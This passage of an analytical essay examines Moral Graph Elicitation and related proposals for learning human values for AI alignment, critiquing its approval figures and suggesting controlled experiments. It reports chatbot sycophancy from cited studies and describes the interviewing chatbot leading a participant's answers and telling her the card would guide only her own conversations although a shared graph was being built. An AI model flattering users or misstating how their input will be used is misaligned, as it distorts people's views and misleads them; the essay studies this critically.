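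The researchers used PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, to find the leading values. A value gains rank when other values point to it, and gains more if those values rank highly. The researchers compare this to hiring by asking everyone for the best person they know and following the recommendations, instead of holding a vote.

Half of the participants finished within about 15 minutes, and 97% produced a card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop in which the values could not be put in order.

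The researchers also looked for signs that the process detects expertise. In 60 conversations, the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value, "Informed Autonomy", came from 22% of these conversations. As more people took part, it rose to the top of the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one question.

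### What the approval figures measure

Participants liked the process:

| Response | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Felt well represented | 89.1% |
| Thought their value had a fair place in the graph | 89% |
| Gained respect for other participants | 75.2% |
| Learned something about other people's values | 70.3% |

Approval was also no lower among people whose first answers had sounded ideological. Klingefjord and colleagues ran two comparison studies of 300 people each on Pol.is, a website where people vote on one another's short statements. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on all the questions they compared, but its participants had each received a personal interview and may have rated it highly partly because they enjoyed the attention.

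The 89% figure for fairness comes from showing participants their own value beside two neighbours in the graph, one that others had judged wiser and one less wise, and asking whether its position was fair. Participants did not judge all 85 values. An appendix instead gives 89% as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the wiser one over their own. That is a much stronger claim, because a person can think the ranking is fair and still prefer her own value.

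These figures don't show that the cards are free of social pressure. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that pressure is less of a risk in their interviews because people find it hard to describe a policy they have never followed. This is a good reason to expect fewer slogans picked up from others, but Ruth has followed her parents' wishes for years and could describe that policy in great detail.

### What the chatbot may have added

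The published sample interview shows the method's promise and its risks. A Christian woman first says that an abortion would be murder. When the chatbot asks about her own life, she recalls a time in college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. She remembers being scared and says she now thinks more about how others would feel. None of these details would have come out in a survey answer or a slogan.

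But the chatbot also supplies some of the answers. It asks whether reading the Bible makes her more confident and more aligned with her values, and she agrees in almost the same words. Her card, "Religious Adherence", lists feelings of loyalty and blessing, which she never mentioned, and leaves out her fear and her concern for other people's feelings. She objects that she could not encourage people of other religions to follow their faiths. The chatbot tells her the card would guide only its conversations with her, although the study was building a shared graph. She accepts the card, "but only with fellow Christians".

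Research on ordinary chatbots suggests this could be a general problem. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a standard chatbot gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning in 24 of 30 tasks, and more against it in only 2. An interviewer with the same tendency would strengthen whatever a person said first, which may be what their family or church expects them to say. Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions with a chatbot. They also became more confident on average, by a similar amount whether the chatbot was objective or sycophantic. Klingefjord's participants reported leaving their interviews with a clearer idea of what matters, but this is therefore weak evidence that the interviews uncovered values they already held.

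People can also be impressed by an account of their values that is only moderately accurate. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, studied 20 people who had texted a chatbot for a month. An AI system used the conversations to predict their answers to a 57-item questionnaire about values. Its predictions matched their own answers only moderately, but 13 of the 20 left convinced that AI can understand human values. Some of their own answers may have been wrong, but the system also consistently overestimated how much people valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition.

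A similar bias could have affected the moral graph. Participants judged "Faith-anchored personal growth" wiser than "Religious Adherence". The winning card emphasizes a person's own conscience and relationship with faith, so choosing it is a move from tradition towards self-direction. Participants may sincerely have thought this wiser, but they were reading stories that GPT-4 had written to make such moves look like gains in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway people.

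### Experiments that could test the cards

Several controls would help to separate a participant's values from suggestion and pressure:

- **Change the interviewer.** Researchers could randomly assign people to chatbots that make different suggestions. If people who began with similar statements ended up with different cards, the chatbot would be responsible. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) used a comparable design for personal advice, in which people read an answer that either affirmed the user's actions or did not.
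- **Swap the cards.** Some participants could receive a well-written card that expresses somebody else's value. If 80% said that it represented them, the 89.1% would mean very little. The original study included something close to this, since 95% of participants felt that their shared card represented them well. Either the software matched people accurately or people accept such cards easily.
- **Reverse the stories.** Half of the readers could see the imaginary person move from curiosity to discipline. If 70% called one direction wise and 65% said the same of the other, the storytelling would be doing most of the work.
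- **Change the audience.** Researchers could tell half of the participants that their families would see their cards. Any difference would measure the pressure of being seen, though not pressure that people have already absorbed.
- **Come back later.** *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) used a role-playing game to learn people's values about privacy. A few days later, participants answered ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a code on a flyer for a discount, and the researchers compared the answers with a model's predictions. A gap of a year would also help to identify fads.

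Another test would be to use the cards. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on their graph but were preparing to train one on a larger graph. In the podcast, Edelman imagines an assistant that chooses guests for a landlord. It would ask which past guests had felt right and why, look for the same qualities in new applicants, and refer hard cases back to the landlord. Researchers could compare how often the landlord overruled this assistant and one that had seen only the booking records.

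### Standards for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest aligning an AI system with standards for its role, which the people it affects should negotiate, rather than with its user's preferences. Their approach is only partly a rival to thick models of value, since they consider Moral Graph Elicitation a step in the right direction and Tan Zhi-Xuan also co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment*.

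They point out that developers already do something like this. People who compare chatbot answers for training usually judge which one is more helpful, harmless or truthful, not which they would personally enjoy. Their ratings are evidence about a standard, even when developers call them preferences.

For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be what a good assistant does. It admits its uncertainty about what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It respects the person's values, allows those values to change, and considers other people's values too.

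This lets an assistant act well without first solving the bundling problem. It could tell either of the two lawyers what the new job would involve, ask what she hopes to get from it and leave the decision to her. A careers adviser does much the same without knowing which client is under pressure.

But the problem returns under a more demanding standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request, and that an assistant might dissuade an angry person from acting against their better nature. An assistant that hesitates before drafting Ruth's furious letter to her parents has to decide whether her anger is a passing mood or her first honest feeling in years. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that when preferences adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, it is not obvious how to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

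### Preferences that form in the conversation

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, question whether there is a finished set of values for an interviewer to find. They argue that people's preferences have several layers, from momentary wants to lasting values, change over time, and are partly constructed through interaction. Asking people what they want is therefore already an intervention. On this view, the chatbot's influence on the Christian woman's card is normal, and researchers should ask whether it was acceptable.

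They propose five limits on how an AI system may influence someone:

- **Inner coherence.** It should not increase conflict between a person's layers of preference beyond a set amount.
- **Reflective endorsement.** The person should not look back on the interaction with too much regret.
- **Bounded influence.** It should not change the person's preferences too much or too fast.
- **Epistemic integrity.** It should not worsen factual errors that affect what the person wants.
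- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

Some of these limits would be easy to satisfy in bad ways. If Tom stopped caring about his friend, his values would no longer conflict with his scrolling, and he would look back on his evenings without regret. Bounded influence is meant to prevent such changes. It compares a person's preferences at each time t with what they would have been under some baseline, such as no intervention, and limits the total difference:

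Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Here Δ(t) is the difference at time t and B is the most total influence the system is allowed to have. Suppose researchers score Tom's taste for short videos from 0 to 10. His score would stay at 3 for four weeks without the recommender, but his weekly scores with the recommender are 3, 4, 5 and 6. The weekly differences are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6. If B is 4, the recommender has exceeded the limit.

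The same rule could prevent an assistant from helping Paul. Suppose his desire for heroin would stay at 9 if nobody intervened, but an assistant that guides him into treatment brings it down to 7, then 5, then 3. The differences from 9 add up to 12, three times the limit. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for addiction, and they allow others, such as what a human tutor would do in education. A developer could therefore compare the assistant with a good doctor, but a developer who chooses that baseline has already assumed that Paul would be better off without the craving.

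Kanwal and Tran criticize *Full-Stack Alignment* as largely descriptive, because it specifies what good representations of value should look like but gives no mechanism for training a system to use them. The criticism is fair, although their own framework doesn't specify how to measure preferences or where to set the limits. The main advantage of their framework is that it covers what happens after an interview. A values card records what a person endorsed on one day, and an assistant that talks to that person daily for the next five years may change what they would endorse.

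### Open assumptions are still assumptions

Thick models rely on judgements about what is good for people, just as the economists' rules for discarding choices do. Someone has to decide that values concern living well and differ from tastes, and what makes one value wiser than another.

On the podcast, the host asks Edelman how a grammar for values can avoid building in its designers' values. Edelman suggests two checks. A good grammar should be able to express values that people already recognize, such as particular styles of honesty, and it should be unable to express things that are not values, such as the phrase "purple flamingos". He has been impressed with how his own model does. But someone has to decide which examples count as values, and people would disagree about the difficult cases.

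His way of separating values from tastes has trouble with such cases. He says that people are happy for others to prefer vanilla and nobody wants a wiser taste in ice cream, whereas someone learning to hire staff would welcome a mentor with better judgement. But many people take lessons in wine, and Colin might love to learn from an experienced collector. Either these interests are values, or the test does not separate fads from values.

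The format also favours some moral views. Edelman's definition of values excludes visions of what is right for everyone. The Christian woman holds such a view, since she thinks other religions are false and that it would be wrong to encourage them. Her card recorded this as a wish to help users follow "their religious beliefs", which she had explicitly rejected. A developer may have good reasons not to build her view into a chatbot that serves people of every faith, but those reasons concern how people with different beliefs should live together, so the format is not a neutral way to record what she values.

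Edelman and colleagues reply that every method of learning what people care about depends on some theory of value, and that it is better to state the theory openly so that people can inspect and dispute it. This defence is reasonable, because anyone can read a values card and disagree with it, which is hardly possible with a reward model trained on a million thumbs-up ratings. But Bernheim and Rangel's method is open to inspection too, so openness does not give thick models an advantage over every rival.

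The stronger argument for thick models is that they contain information the other methods lack. A card could give a language model the value behind a choice, which the models in the Deep Value Benchmark were poor at inferring. That helps only if the card is accurate, which openness does not guarantee. Readers of the moral graph can see that "Religious Adherence" ranks below "Faith-anchored personal growth" and can trace both cards back to the people who described them, but the graph doesn't show how people would have voted if a member of the woman's church had written the stories.
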